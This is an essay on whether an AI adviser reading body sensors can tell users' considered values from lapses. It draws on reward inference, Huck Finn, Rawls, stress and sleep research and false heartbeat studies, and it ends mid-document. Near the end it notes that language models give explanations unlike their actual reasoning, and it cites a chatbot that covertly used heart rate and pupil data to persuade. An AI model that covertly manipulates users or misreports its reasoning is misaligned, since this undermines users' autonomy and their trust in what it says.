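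The proof still holds if the adviser records a sensor reading, such as pupil width, with each action, because for any reward function one can describe a person who produces those actions and readings. To rule out any reward function, the adviser needs an assumption that connects the readings to the person's values. It might assume that pupils widen in proportion to how much a person values what she sees, or in proportion to how strongly it tempts her away from what she values. Wide pupils at the sight of lamb would be evidence that she values meat under the first assumption, and evidence against it under the second. A more precise eye tracker would not help the adviser choose between these assumptions.

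Researchers could test the two assumptions by asking people which foods they value and which merely tempt them. But the theorem applies to their answers too, since speaking is also behaviour. "I don't want to eat animals" is evidence of a value only if the guest is sincere and knows what she values. Still, her statement is about the question at issue, whether she endorses eating meat, while the width of her pupils has no such content until someone interprets it. She can also explain her statement, qualify it or take it back.

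### Assumptions that people already share

People work out each other's values every day, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that people share what they call normative assumptions about what humans are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope that a few such assumptions would let a machine infer the rest from data.

The best reply to the underdetermination argument is to assume that people mostly pursue what they want. This rules out the strangest explanations, including the anti-rational guest. But it does not distinguish a guest who has come to accept eating meat from one who keeps giving in to temptation, since both mostly pursue what they want. To tell them apart, an adviser needs a more specific assumption about when a choice counts as a lapse, and people agree much less about that. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research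 in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

Whichever assumptions a designer makes, it helps to write them down. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a standard way to do so for robots that learn from people. They treat each piece of human behaviour as a choice, often an unspoken one, from a set of options. The designer has to specify three things: the options, what each option would lead to (the "grounding"), and a number β for how reliably the person picks what she wants. In its simpler form, the rule is

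P(choosing c) = exp(β × r(c)) / [the sum of exp(β × r) over all the options]

where r(c) is the reward of whatever option c leads to. For example, a person who switches off a robot could have left it alone. Switching it off leads to a robot that stops where it is, and leaving it alone leads to whatever the robot was about to do. The robot can infer that she prefers the stop, and avoid similar plans in future. Jeon and colleagues describe people as constantly leaking information of this kind. Even a neat row of shoes by the door suggests that somebody wanted them there.

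In the dinner example, the guest chooses between meat and rice, and the adviser considers two hypotheses: meat is worth one point more to her than rice, or one point less. With β set at 2, the rule gives her an 88% chance of taking the meat under the first hypothesis and a 12% chance under the second. If the adviser initially considers the two equally likely, seeing her take the meat once makes it 88% sure that meat is worth more to her.

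That confidence depends on the value assumed for β. The formula uses only the product of β and r, so a person with β = 2 and one set of rewards behaves the same as a person with β = −2 and the opposite rewards. If the adviser assumed β = −2, as for the anti-rational guest, the same serving of meat would leave it 88% sure that meat is worth less to her. Designers avoid this ambiguity by requiring β to be positive, which is a normative assumption, though an easy one to accept.

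A positive β still treats every mistake as random noise, but lapses are not random. If the guest struggles with meat at every dinner party and gives in each time, each lapse multiplies the adviser's odds that she prefers meat by about 7.4. After five dinners, those odds are about 22,000 to 1, whatever she thinks afterwards. Because the assumption of randomness is wrong, more data makes the adviser more certain of the wrong answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work showing that repeated mistakes distort inferences of this kind.

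The adviser can also be wrong about which options the guest considered, as Jeon and colleagues warn, because nobody observes them directly. The adviser might assume that she chose between meat and rice when she saw herself as choosing between pleasing her host and embarrassing him. Her decision would then be evidence of how much she values courtesy, but hardly any evidence of how she feels about meat.

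Pupil width fits this scheme badly because the guest doesn't choose it from a set of alternatives. A designer would need a separate theory of what makes pupils widen. Gaze fits better because people partly control it, but the designer must still decide what a look leads to.

### When impulse and judgement pull apart

A better model would allow for people acting against their own judgement. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, but she may be hoping that he moves it out of reach. If she had emptied a bowl of salad instead, she would probably be glad of more.

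Their model applies this to someone scrolling through posts on an online platform. They assume that the platform only wants to make its users happy, so that any harm comes from misunderstanding the users and not from greed. The user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, labelled system 1 and system 2. After each post, there is a probability p that impulse carries her to the next one, whatever her reflective side thinks. There is also a probability q that her reflective side still wants more. Once it has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to her. Before that point, a post is worth v on average, and every post costs her W, the value of whatever she could have done instead. As long as visiting is worthwhile for her at all, the averages for one visit are

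posts seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The terms with q cover the posts she wants, and the terms with p cover the posts she sees after she has had enough. The table compares two invented platforms, with v = 4 and W = 1.

| Platform | q | p | Posts she wants | Extra posts | Total seen | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like salad | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 14 |
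| Like chips | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

She sees an average of six posts per visit on either platform but benefits seven times as much from one as from the other. Swapping p and q does not change the distribution of visit lengths, so timing more visits would not reveal which kind of platform it is.

Trying to lengthen the visits can then do harm. If the second platform raises only p, her benefit falls to zero by the time her visits average eight posts. If it raises p further, she stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can change only p, the setting that maximises time on the platform leaves the user with no benefit. To the platform's analysts, its most engaged users would seem to quit without warning.

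Body data could help distinguish the two platforms. A sensor that detected every impulse to see one more post would respond after about half of the posts on the first platform and 80% on the second. But an impulse isn't always unwelcome. On the first platform, an average visit includes three such impulses and only one post the user would rather have skipped. An adviser that counted each impulse as a lapse would overestimate her regrets threefold. To estimate how many impulses were unwelcome, it would need information about when her reflective side wanted to stop.

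Kleinberg and colleagues recommend asking users what they want. A platform could survey some of its users about how much time they want to spend there, compare their answers with the time they do spend, and use the difference to interpret its records of everyone else. An adviser could do the same for one person, using a few honest answers to interpret a much larger amount of sensor data.

The model rests on another normative assumption, that the reflective side's preferences are the user's actual preferences. This is hard to object to when the choice is about potato chips, but it is less safe when someone has reflected badly.

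### A feeling that was better than the principle

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck, a boy of 13 or 14, travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck's society has taught him that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner, and he believes it. His conscience torments him, and he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Two armed slave hunters stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth, can't get the words out, and replies that the man is white. Afterwards he feels wretched and blames himself for being too weak to do right.

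An adviser that relied on Huck's testimony would have supported the principle he stated after thinking the matter over, and treated his reluctance to betray his friend as an obstacle. Advice "by his own values" might have helped him find the courage to go through with the betrayal. If a sensor had revealed how deep his reluctance went, the adviser might have had reason to stop.

Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgement akrasia. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth* (2002), uses Huck to illustrate "inverse akrasia", in which a person does the right thing against his own judgement. On her reading, Huck has spent weeks talking with Jim and has come to perceive him as a full person, without ever concluding that he is one. Huck even apologises to Jim, to his own surprise. When he can't turn Jim in, he is responding to a real moral reason that he would not recognise as one. Arpaly thinks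 such people are common. She describes a student who carries *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness, but loses sleep helping his classmates. A review of her book *Unprincipled Virtue* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews supports her view that good people often don't clearly understand their own motives.

This is a serious objection to relying on testimony alone. Considered values depend on good conditions for reflection, and Huck's were poor. He was frightened and hurried, which John Rawls thought disqualified a moral judgement, and he had grown up among people who treated slavery as common sense. If he had reflected under better conditions, he might have kept the feeling and dropped the principle. His reluctance would then have been better evidence of his considered values than anything he said.

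But Huck's case doesn't show that feelings are generally a better guide than principles. Arpaly also mentions people who hold liberal views and cross the road when someone of another race approaches. Their reactions contradict their principles, as Huck's do, but in their case the principles are better.

In *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, Clarke (2020) argues from the rest of the novel that even Huck's feelings were unreliable. When Jim says that he will get his children out of slavery, Huck feels sorry for the man who owns them. Later, Huck and Tom Sawyer find Jim locked in a cabin. They could easily free him, but Tom wants an adventure, so they keep him there for three weeks and fill the cabin with rats and snakes. They also hide a piece of brass in his food, which badly damages his teeth, and Huck is pleased with how well the trick worked. Clarke concludes that Huck's sympathies often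 follow the principles of a slave-owning society and so can't be relied on to correct them. He doubts that Huck ever recognised Jim as a person. An adviser that trusted Huck's bodily reactions over his words would have been right in the canoe, but wrong about Jim's children and the brass.

### Could a sensor tell Huck from the dinner guest?

The guest who eats the lamb and Huck, who protects his friend, both act against a stated principle because of a strong reaction. An adviser should support the guest's principle but question Huck's. The table compares both cases with that of the person who crosses the road, using Arpaly's reading of Huck.

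| Person | Stated principle | Reaction against it | Which would probably survive reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner guest | Do not eat animals | Appetite | The principle |
| Huck | Return people who escape slavery to their owners | Recognition of Jim as a person | The reaction |
| Person who crosses the road | Treat everyone alike | Unease about another race | The principle |

A watch would probably record a raised pulse in all of them, and two armed men would be enough to explain Huck's. Laboratory research has found no distinctive bodily pattern even for basic emotions such as fear, so it gives little reason to expect one for recognising another person's humanity.

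The adviser could not distinguish the guest's case from Huck's by looking for guilt afterwards, because both feel it. The guest feels guilty for breaking a principle that she would keep on reflection, and Huck for breaking one that he should abandon. Huck also concludes that he would feel "just the same way I do now" if he had given Jim up. If he is right, a sensor that detected guilt perfectly would have given the same reading whichever choice he made.

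A long record is more promising than a single reading because it can show what a reaction depends on. If the guest's response to meat grows when she is hungry and fades once she has eaten, it is probably appetite. If Huck's reluctance appears whether or not he is hungry, tired or in danger, and has grown with every week he has known Jim, appetite and fear are poor explanations. This is the strongest case for body data in this debate, because a long record could reveal a trend that Huck hadn't noticed and so couldn't have reported. The record would still not distinguish him from the person who crosses the road, whose unease may be just as steady and have also grown over the years.

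The adviser might not even be able to settle the dispute about Huck. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett explains Huck's behaviour by sympathy, and Arpaly takes him to mean that Huck is merely too soft-hearted to see a man in chains. She compares such a reflex to people's fondness for animals with big eyes, and thinks it would earn Huck no praise. To separate the two explanations, the adviser would have to know whether Huck was responding to Jim's distress or to Jim as a person. Huck met both at once on the raft, so the adviser would need comparisons, such as how he reacts to a trapped animal or to Jim when Jim is cheerful. Even then, somebody would have to judge that Jim's personhood is a reason to protect him and that the smell of lamb is no reason to eat it, because the readings don't show what counts as a good reason.

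Lang proposes that an adviser should normally support the outlook that its user endorses after deliberation, but he cites Huck as a reason to allow exceptions. Deciding when to make one is part of the Anchoring Problem. A sensor could at least help the adviser notice when it faces that decision. If the sensor detected that Huck grows tense whenever he plans to report Jim, the adviser could ask him what makes it so hard. He might answer that he is weak, as he does in the novel, or he might start to talk about Jim.

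## Can body data help tell a considered judgement from a lapse?

The morning after the dinner, the guest tells her adviser that she no longer minds eating meat. Her watch recorded four hours of sleep. That might be a reason to give less weight to what she says that morning, but the sleep record can't show what she values.

Philosophers and economists have proposed rules for setting aside judgements that people make under bad conditions. Sensors can detect some of those conditions, but this is only weak evidence of a lapse. In experiments, stress and lost sleep impair people's memory, but their effects on what people choose are mostly small or inconsistent. An adviser could ask the user a question after a bad night's sleep, but shouldn't overrule her because of it.

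### Rawls's conditions for a considered judgement

John Rawls proposed testing moral principles against people's judgements about what is right, in a 1951 article and later in section 9 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He relied on considered judgements, those in which our moral capacities are least likely to be distorted. In a passage that Edward quotes, Rawls discards judgements that people make hesitantly, with little confidence, or when upset or frightened. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* also lists tiredness, intoxication and having something to gain or lose as reasons to discard a judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the person judging needs the ability, opportunity and desire to make the right decision.

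Rawls then looks for principles that fit the remaining judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, he may revise either one, even though the judgement passed the test. He continues until the principles and judgements agree.

These conditions concern how someone reached a judgement rather than what she concluded, so an adviser could apply them without taking a view on whether eating meat is wrong. But Rawls was looking for principles of justice, so a designer who used his conditions to find one person's values would be putting them to a new use.

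Rawls's rule of setting aside hesitant judgements is the hardest to accept. Edward reports that the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath criticise Rawls's instructions on which judgements to set aside, but thinks Rawls's followers have an answer. A person may hesitate because she has correctly seen that the arguments are evenly balanced. People also hesitate most over the decisions they want help with, such as a parent's care, so an adviser that discarded every hesitant judgement would know least about their values on those decisions.

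### When economists discount a choice

When people's choices conflict, it is hard to infer from them what makes people better off. In *Beyond revealed preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) propose relying on the choices that don't conflict. They define a person as unambiguously choosing option x over option y, written x P* y, if she never chooses y when x is available.

The test covers choices made under different "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may affect a choice but don't change what the person gets. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, counts hunger at the time of choosing as an ancillary condition, but treats hunger at the time of eating as part of the option's description because it affects what the meal will be like.

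Suppose the guest has chosen lentils over lamb nine times and lamb over lentils once. She has not unambiguously chosen either, so the rule cannot determine which is better for her. Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to remove a choice from the record if other evidence shows that the person misunderstood her options. If the guest mistook the lamb stew for mushroom stew, the adviser can delete that choice, and lentils are then better for her under the rule. Because a single deletion can produce a clear verdict, a mistaken one can do a lot of harm.

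Bernheim gives the example of a person who picks x when someone describes the options aloud, and y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, or a brain scan shows impaired visual processing, he would trust the choice of x. The choice of y is suspect because the person could not take in the facts, not because anyone disapproves of the result. Simpler evidence may be enough, such as the person later saying that she misunderstood something.

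Bernheim and Rangel applied this idea to addiction, arguing from neuroscience that repeated drug use damages the brain's ability to forecast rewards when the person meets cues associated with the drug. In their view, choices made near those cues rest on bad forecasts, so economists should look instead at choices made elsewhere, such as a commitment made in advance. An adviser following this argument might learn more from its user's location than from her pulse, because location could show whether she was near the cues.

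Under this rule, four hours of sleep would not be enough reason for the adviser to delete the guest's choice of lamb, because a tired person usually knows what she is eating. The adviser would also need evidence that tiredness had stopped her from understanding the choice.

### What a sensor could contribute

The two procedures differ in which judgements they exclude, and sensors help more with some conditions than with others.

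| Condition | Rawls's test | Bernheim and Rangel's test | What a device could record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upset or frightened | Set the judgement aside | Keep the choice unless she misunderstood the facts | A faster pulse, which excitement also causes |
| Short of sleep | Set aside, if tiredness counts as a distortion | Keep the choice unless she misunderstood the facts | Hours of sleep, fairly well |
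| Hesitant | Set aside | Keep the choice unless she misunderstood the facts | A slow answer, which caution or distraction also causes |
| Unaware of an important fact | Set aside, if she had no proper opportunity to judge | Remove the choice | Sometimes, where she looked |
| Likely to profit from the answer | Set aside | Keep the choice | Nothing useful |

Gaze may be the most useful signal for Bernheim and Rangel's purpose. If a user signs an insurance policy without looking at the page of exclusions, the adviser has direct evidence that she may have missed something important, and it doesn't have to interpret her feelings. She may already have known what the page said, but the adviser can easily ask.

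For stress and sleep, the adviser needs to know how much they affect people's decisions, as well as whether they were present.

### Does stress change what people choose?

Researchers have studied patience by offering people a choice such as €20 now or €40 in a month. In *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024) pooled 11 studies that compared stressed people with a control group. They found no consistent effect. The average difference was −0.18 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.57 to 0.20, which is wide enough to include a moderate effect.

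Studies disagree about how stress affects risk-taking. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* cites studies in which stress made men bolder and women more cautious, made only men more cautious, made everyone more cautious, or had no effect. In *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, people chose a gamble over a certain win less often after stress. The researchers suggest that this was because the certain win took less effort to assess. Their result contradicts Starcke and Brand's meta-analysis of 32 studies. Stress might also make choices more erratic without changing how much risk people want to take, and these two effects are hard to distinguish in small experiments.

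Findings on stress and moral decisions are also inconsistent. *Anticipatory Stress Increases Deontological Inclinations* describes experiments in which acute stress made people less likely to accept harming one person to save several. Zou, Wu and Liu (2025), in *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found*, examined a similar claim about chronic stress. They reanalysed the original data and ran a preregistered replication, and found no detectable effect in either.

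Stress can make people less generous or more generous. Forbes, Aydogan and colleagues (2024), in *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour*, found that stressed people made less effort on behalf of others. But in *Social Value Orientation Moderated the Effect of Acute Stress*, stressed participants gave away about 37 tokens on average, compared with 29 in the control group. The difference was roughly 0.45 standard deviations in a sample of about 80 people, and it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047).

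An average can also hide opposite effects. In *The acute effects of stress on dishonesty are moderated by individual differences*, Speer, Martinovici and colleagues (2023) measured cheating without participants' knowledge. Stress made the relatively dishonest participants cheat more and the relatively honest ones cheat less. If that holds more widely, a choice under stress may be more typical of a person than her other choices, and an adviser that treated it as out of character would be mistaken. It could still be a habit she wants to break.

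Stress has clearer effects on thinking than on choice. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), a meta-analysis, found that stress impaired cognitive flexibility and working memory, which holds information for immediate use. A stressed person may therefore lose track of one of her options, the kind of failure Bernheim and Rangel have in mind.

### What lost sleep does

Sleep research shows a similar gap. *Sleep Deprivation and Memory* reports that people who lost sleep before learning something remembered it 0.62 standard deviations worse on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average sleep-deprived person did worse than about 73% of rested people. Losing sleep after learning had a smaller effect, 0.28 standard deviations.

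*Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* reviewed 25 articles, 16 of which linked lost sleep to worse decisions. The review didn't pool their results, so the count doesn't show how large the effect is. In one of the studies, several nights of short sleep increased risk-taking, but a single night without sleep made no significant difference.

Ordinary sleep loss may matter less. *Framing effect, probability distortion, and gambling tendency without feedback* found that two nights of restricted sleep did not change how much people gambled, how they responded to the wording of a gamble or how they treated probabilities. The researchers note that earlier studies used more extreme sleep loss and that positive results may be more likely to be published. *Limited change in adolescent value-based risk choices following acute sleep restriction* compared adolescents who slept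 about six hours with others who slept about nine, and found that the shorter sleep had a limited effect on their choices about risk.

People also differ in how well they cope with lost sleep. *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent* found large differences among younger adults, so four hours might affect the guest much more or less than it would someone else.

*A meta-analysis of blood glucose effects on human decision making* (2016) found that low blood sugar made people decide more intuitively only in situations unrelated to food. A low glucose reading would therefore give the adviser little reason to discount the guest's choice of lamb for dinner.

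None of these experiments measured lapses from people's own values. If stress makes someone give more money away, she may be living up to her values or departing from them. To find out, researchers would have to ask people what they value, record what they choose under different conditions, and ask them later which choices they stand by.

### Three explanations for a change of mind

The guest's adviser faces Lang's Anchoring Problem if it has told her that she wants to be a vegetarian and she replies that she no longer does. Lang considers three explanations:

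1. The model is wrong. She may have bought lentils for a flatmate and never have wanted to give up meat.
2. She has changed. The model was accurate once, but her values are now different.
3. She is making excuses, or doesn't know her own mind. She still holds the value but denies it, perhaps because she feels bad about the lamb.

If the adviser always keeps to its model of the user, it can't recognise a real change in her, but if it always follows her latest statement, it may help her excuse choices she will regret. Lang expects the user's wording to separate an inaccurate model ("I never cared about that") from a real change ("I no longer care"), but someone making excuses could say either.

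He is suspicious when a person finds a principle hard to live by and then concludes that it is wrong. Living up to one's values often feels too demanding at the time. But the difficulty can also lead a person to realize that she never fully accepted the principle, so the same words may be an excuse from one person and a sincere conclusion from another.

On Lang's reading of the philosopher Agnes Callard, weakness of will occurs only in intrinsic conflicts, where desires oppose each other directly. For example, someone may want meat and also reject her pleasure in it as a reason to eat it. Someone with one day in a town who must choose between a hike and a concert has no such conflict, because the two values are compatible even though she can't act on both that day. If the guest ate the lamb because she thought her host's hospitality mattered more that evening, she may simply have made a difficult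 choice. The adviser should check this before it looks at her sleep data.

Lang suggests that a feeling of having betrayed oneself may indicate a lapse, while a feeling of estrangement from the old value may indicate a real change. He treats these feelings as fallible evidence, because Huckleberry Finn felt guilty for doing the right thing. A sensor would also have trouble telling guilt from estrangement.

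### How far a bad night should move the adviser

Suppose, to use invented figures, that the adviser starts with a 30% chance that the guest's announcement is a lapse. It then sees a signal, such as a short night or a high stress score. The strength of this evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the signal if she has lapsed divided by the chance of seeing it if she hasn't. By Bayes' rule,

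odds of a lapse afterwards = odds of a lapse before × likelihood ratio

The starting odds of a lapse are 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. If the signal is twice as likely in a lapse as in a considered judgement, the odds rise to about 0.86.

| Likelihood ratio | Chance of a lapse after the signal |
|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 30% |
| 1.2 | 34% |
| 2 | 46% |
| 21 | 90% |

With a ratio of 2, it is still more likely than not that she means what she says. With a ratio of 1.2, the adviser has learned almost nothing. Neither figure would justify overriding her. Even a 90% probability of a lapse wouldn't settle what the adviser should do, because she would still be entitled to decide what she eats.

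A ratio of 2 is also optimistic for lost sleep. Suppose one in five of her announcements follows a bad night. Lapses would have to make up 46% of the announcements after bad nights and 26% of the others. If her tendency to lapse follows a bell curve, bad nights would have to raise it by about 0.55 standard deviations. For a ratio of 1.2, the shares would be 34% and 29%, and the increase about 0.14 standard deviations. Nobody has measured the actual increase, but the null results on sleep and risk give no reason to expect the larger one.

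Sensor errors weaken the evidence further. Suppose stress accompanies 60% of lapses and 30% of sincere changes. Suppose also that a detector is right 68% of the time, whether or not the person is stressed, which is roughly the accuracy of the heart-signal model that Uendes and colleagues tested during everyday activities. The detector would give an alert in about 54% of lapses and 43% of sincere changes. The ratio between the two falls from 2 to 1.25, and the chance of a lapse after an alert is only 35%.

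Several weak signals could add up if they were independent. Two signals with a ratio of 2 each would raise the chance of a lapse to 63%. But a short night can raise the next day's stress score, so treating the two as separate evidence would count much of the same information twice.

### Strong feelings, numbness and paternalism

Strong emotion can accompany an insight. Someone who visits a slaughterhouse may be badly upset and conclude, correctly by her own values, that she should stop eating meat. Rawls's test would exclude that judgement while she was upset. *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations* reviews evidence that stress can promote empathy and altruism. In one example, young men became more trusting and shared more after a stressful task. An adviser that discounted every judgement made under stress could discount those prompted by compassion as well as those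 prompted by panic.

Rawls's followers could reply that she can judge the matter again when she is calm, and that a real insight should still seem right to her then. This is a good reason for an adviser to postpone a verdict rather than delete the judgement. But the reply assumes that people judge better when they are calm. Someone who has become used to cruelty at work may describe it with a steady pulse, and so may someone who is depressed or sedated. In the sensor data, their numbness would look like good conditions for judgement.

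Bernheim discusses a related dispute about a person who chooses one thing for tomorrow and the opposite when tomorrow comes. Some economists trust the earlier choice because she made it at a distance from temptation. Others could reply that she appreciates a reward properly only in the moment. Bernheim thinks neither position is obviously better and would keep both choices, accepting that they leave the question open. By that reasoning, the guest's calm resolution in January doesn't automatically outrank her enjoyment of the lamb in June.

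The filter also invites paternalism, because whoever decides which states count as bad conditions can remove the judgements they dislike. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish the preferences that explain a person's choices from "normative preferences", which represent her actual interests. *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent* criticises a common version of this approach, in which people have stable preferences that psychological influences distort. It argues that psychology does not support the idea that each person contains a rational agent with those preferences.

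Thoma (2021) discusses a similar criticism by the economist Robert Sugden and argues that such proposals need different normative foundations to be even minimally plausible. If the criticism is right, the adviser can't assume that the guest is her real self only when she is rested and calm. It may only be favouring one of her moods when it removes what she says while tired.

This objection applies less to Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which doesn't assume that people have true preferences and disregards a choice mainly when there is evidence of a factual mistake. It would apply more strongly to an adviser that disregarded choices only because the person was tired.

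Designers could also introduce a bias by checking body data only when a user departs from the model. The guest may have resolved to give up meat late at night, after a distressing film and a bad week. The adviser should apply the same test to that resolution as to her later change of mind. If it examines her sleep only before the change of mind, the older value will look better founded than it is.

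### Asking her about it

Lang's answer to the Anchoring Problem is "co-reasoning", a continuing discussion in which the adviser and the user give each other reasons. The adviser can compare the user's behaviour over long periods, while the user knows what has happened in her life and how she interprets it. Lang wants the adviser to have more authority than a flatterer but less than someone who decides for her.

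When a user contradicts something she said earlier, the adviser should point out the discrepancy and explain the reason for doubt, so that she can answer. A sudden, large and unexplained change calls for a fuller explanation than a small one. She has to give reasons for thinking her values have changed, but she doesn't have to prove the new ones are right.

In the guest's case, the adviser might say, "In January you wanted to stop eating meat, and today you say you don't mind it. You slept four hours, which may have nothing to do with it. Has something changed?" She might reply that she did sleep badly but has had doubts since visiting her sister's farm in spring.

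Her answer, unlike the sleep record, gives the adviser specific things to ask about, such as what she saw at the farm and whether she now accepts eating all meat or only meat from farms like her sister's. If she convinces it that her aims have changed, it should revise its model. If she says instead that she was ashamed of eating the lamb and would rather not talk about vegetarianism, her own account gives the adviser some evidence of a lapse.

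This works only if the adviser gives its actual reasons. Lang acknowledges that language models sometimes give explanations that don't match how they reached an answer. Showing the guest her sleep record would let her check the reading, but it wouldn't prove that the reading prompted the question. The adviser may have been more influenced by a pattern in her shopping, or the guest may have been more influenced by an argument the adviser never mentioned.

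Co-reasoning also favours people who are good at explaining themselves. An articulate user may persuade her adviser to accept an excuse, while someone who has sincerely changed may be unable to say why. Lang accepts that people cannot explain some changes by introspection. When the evidence is unclear, he recommends that the adviser leave its models as they are until it learns more. This is cautious, but it keeps the old values in place by default, which disadvantages users who have changed but cannot explain why.

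The adviser can reduce that drawback by separating its model of the guest from the advice it gives her. It could mark her vegetarianism as uncertain, help her with tonight's dinner according to what she says now, and raise the subject again when she has slept. If she gives the same answer after a week of good nights, her four hours of sleep are no longer a reason to doubt it. Waiting does little harm when the choice is about meals, but it would be much harder to justify if she were refusing an operation that had to take place that day.

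## Can an adviser that reads body signals change what the user thinks?

When the adviser mentions that the guest slept only four hours, it also suggests to her why she might have changed her mind. She may accept that explanation because it comes from a sensor, even if the real reason was the visit to her sister's farm. An adviser could influence its user this way without anyone intending it.

Experiments give some reason for concern. False or slanted information about people's bodies has changed how they rate pictures, describe their own emotions and behave, though some attempts to repeat these results failed. People have also defended moral and political opinions that they never expressed, and in one line of research part of the change in their opinions lasted at least a week. There is less evidence on deliberate influence. In one experiment, a chatbot seemed more persuasive when it had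 hidden access to the 24 participants' heart rate and pupil size.

### False heartbeats

In 1966 the psychologist Stuart Valins showed men pictures of semi-nude women and played prerecorded sounds that he said were their own heartbeats. The men reported the strongest attraction when the beat sped up, less when it slowed down, and the least when it stayed constant, according to the review *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation*. They may have taken any change in the beat as a sign that a picture had affected them. If they had treated a fast pulse as a measure of attraction, the slowing beat should have produced the lowest ratings.

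Two later repeats agreed that playing men a false, faster heartbeat raises their ratings, but disagreed about a slower one. Botto and colleagues found the same order as Valins, while Stern and colleagues found the lowest ratings for the slowing beat. Valins held that merely believing their heartbeat is changing is enough to affect people (*Behavioral and Physiological Effects of False Heart Rate Feedback*, 1972), but Stern's group thought a real bodily response was also necessary (Fuseda and Nagano, *The effects of false heart rate feedback on attractiveness ratings*, 2014).

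The same cue can push a judgement in the opposite direction. In *An examination of the roles played by meaning of feedback*, Parkinson and Manstead showed 43 students slides of skin diseases, which the students found more unpleasant when the accompanying sounds sped up. People seem to use what they are looking at to judge whether a racing heart is a good or a bad sign.

Some of the effect may come from participants guessing what the experimenter wants. Beck, Elliott and colleagues (1988) tested this in four experiments in *False physiological feedback and emotion*. They varied the instructions, replaced pictures of people with scenic tourist slides, and gave feedback about blinking instead of heart rate. The usual effect appeared under many of these conditions. People are unlikely to judge how much they like a landscape by how they blink, so the feedback may have just made some slides stand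 out.

False heartbeats have been less effective at changing an established fear. Valins and Ray played people fake heartbeats indicating that pictures of snakes did not frighten them, then measured how much they avoided snakes. *Cognitive desensitization and avoidance behavior* partly repeated this work and found no significant difference between groups on any measure of fear.

*Somatosensory false feedback biases emotional ratings through interoceptive embodiment* (Patchitt, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) also reports a mixed result. In a brain scanner, 40 people rated the emotion in photographs of faces while feeling faint vibrations that were 20% faster or slower than their pulse. On average, the vibrations didn't change the ratings. After looking at the data, the researchers tested whether an effect built up within each 20-second block, and found one. For example, frightened and angry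 faces gradually seemed more intense with the faster vibration.

However, vibrations at the person's own recent heart rate made happy faces seem less happy, and this change was about as large. Patchitt and colleagues attribute this to the steady beat, which lacked a pulse's natural variation. If they are right, some of the other changes may also have come from the vibration itself rather than from a false message about arousal.

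In a brain-imaging study described in *Psychophysiology of neural, cognitive and affective integration*, people who heard a falsely fast heartbeat judged neutral faces to be more intense, but their ratings of clearly emotional faces didn't change. The effect was negligible while they squeezed a handgrip, since the exercise explained the racing heart. This suggests that a mistaken reading would influence a user most when she has no other explanation for it and is undecided, as people asking for advice often are.

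### When a device names the feeling

A smartwatch usually describes its wearer's state with a word as well as a number. Hollis and colleagues (2018), in *On Being Told How We Feel*, tested the effect of such descriptions. They presented skin conductance readings to 64 people with the description "stressed", the description "alert and engaged", or no description. Skin conductance rises with sweating, which could fit either description.

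The description significantly changed how people judged their own emotions. Participants could test whether the system was right, but they still deferred to it. Some set aside their own judgement because they believed the system had special access to their feelings. In a separate survey of 188 people, many respondents expected automatic trackers to measure their emotions objectively. Calling a score "stress" when it barely tracks stress could therefore affect how Garmin's customers feel, as well as misinform them.

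Users may also welcome this kind of influence. Patchitt and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people facing a stressful social task wore a device that pulsed on the wrist more slowly than their resting heart rate. They reported less anxiety than people who received no pulses. A nervous speaker might buy such a device, but a personal adviser that used it could no longer treat her calm as evidence of how she feels about speaking.

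False heartbeat feedback may also change moral behaviour. In *Listen to your heart*, Gu, Zhong and Page-Gould (2012) played people a fast or normal heartbeat that was supposedly their own. In the first of four experiments, the fast heartbeat made people more willing to volunteer for a just cause. In the second, it made them less likely to lie for their own gain. The researchers suggest that people took a pounding heart as a sign of moral distress and acted to relieve that distress.

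The heartbeat had less influence on lying when people were mindful or deliberated over the decision. This is reassuring if the aim is to protect people from false readings, but The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, pointed out that careful thought can also weaken a prompt that would have made someone more honest. If Huckleberry Finn had heard his heart pounding as he paddled off to report Jim, he might have turned back, or he might have taken the sound as more proof that he was weak.

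All four experiments come from one team, and independent replications are hard to find. Even the Valins effect, which has been tested many times, varies with the details of the experiment, so hearing a heartbeat through an earbud may not reliably make people behave better.

### Opinions that people never expressed

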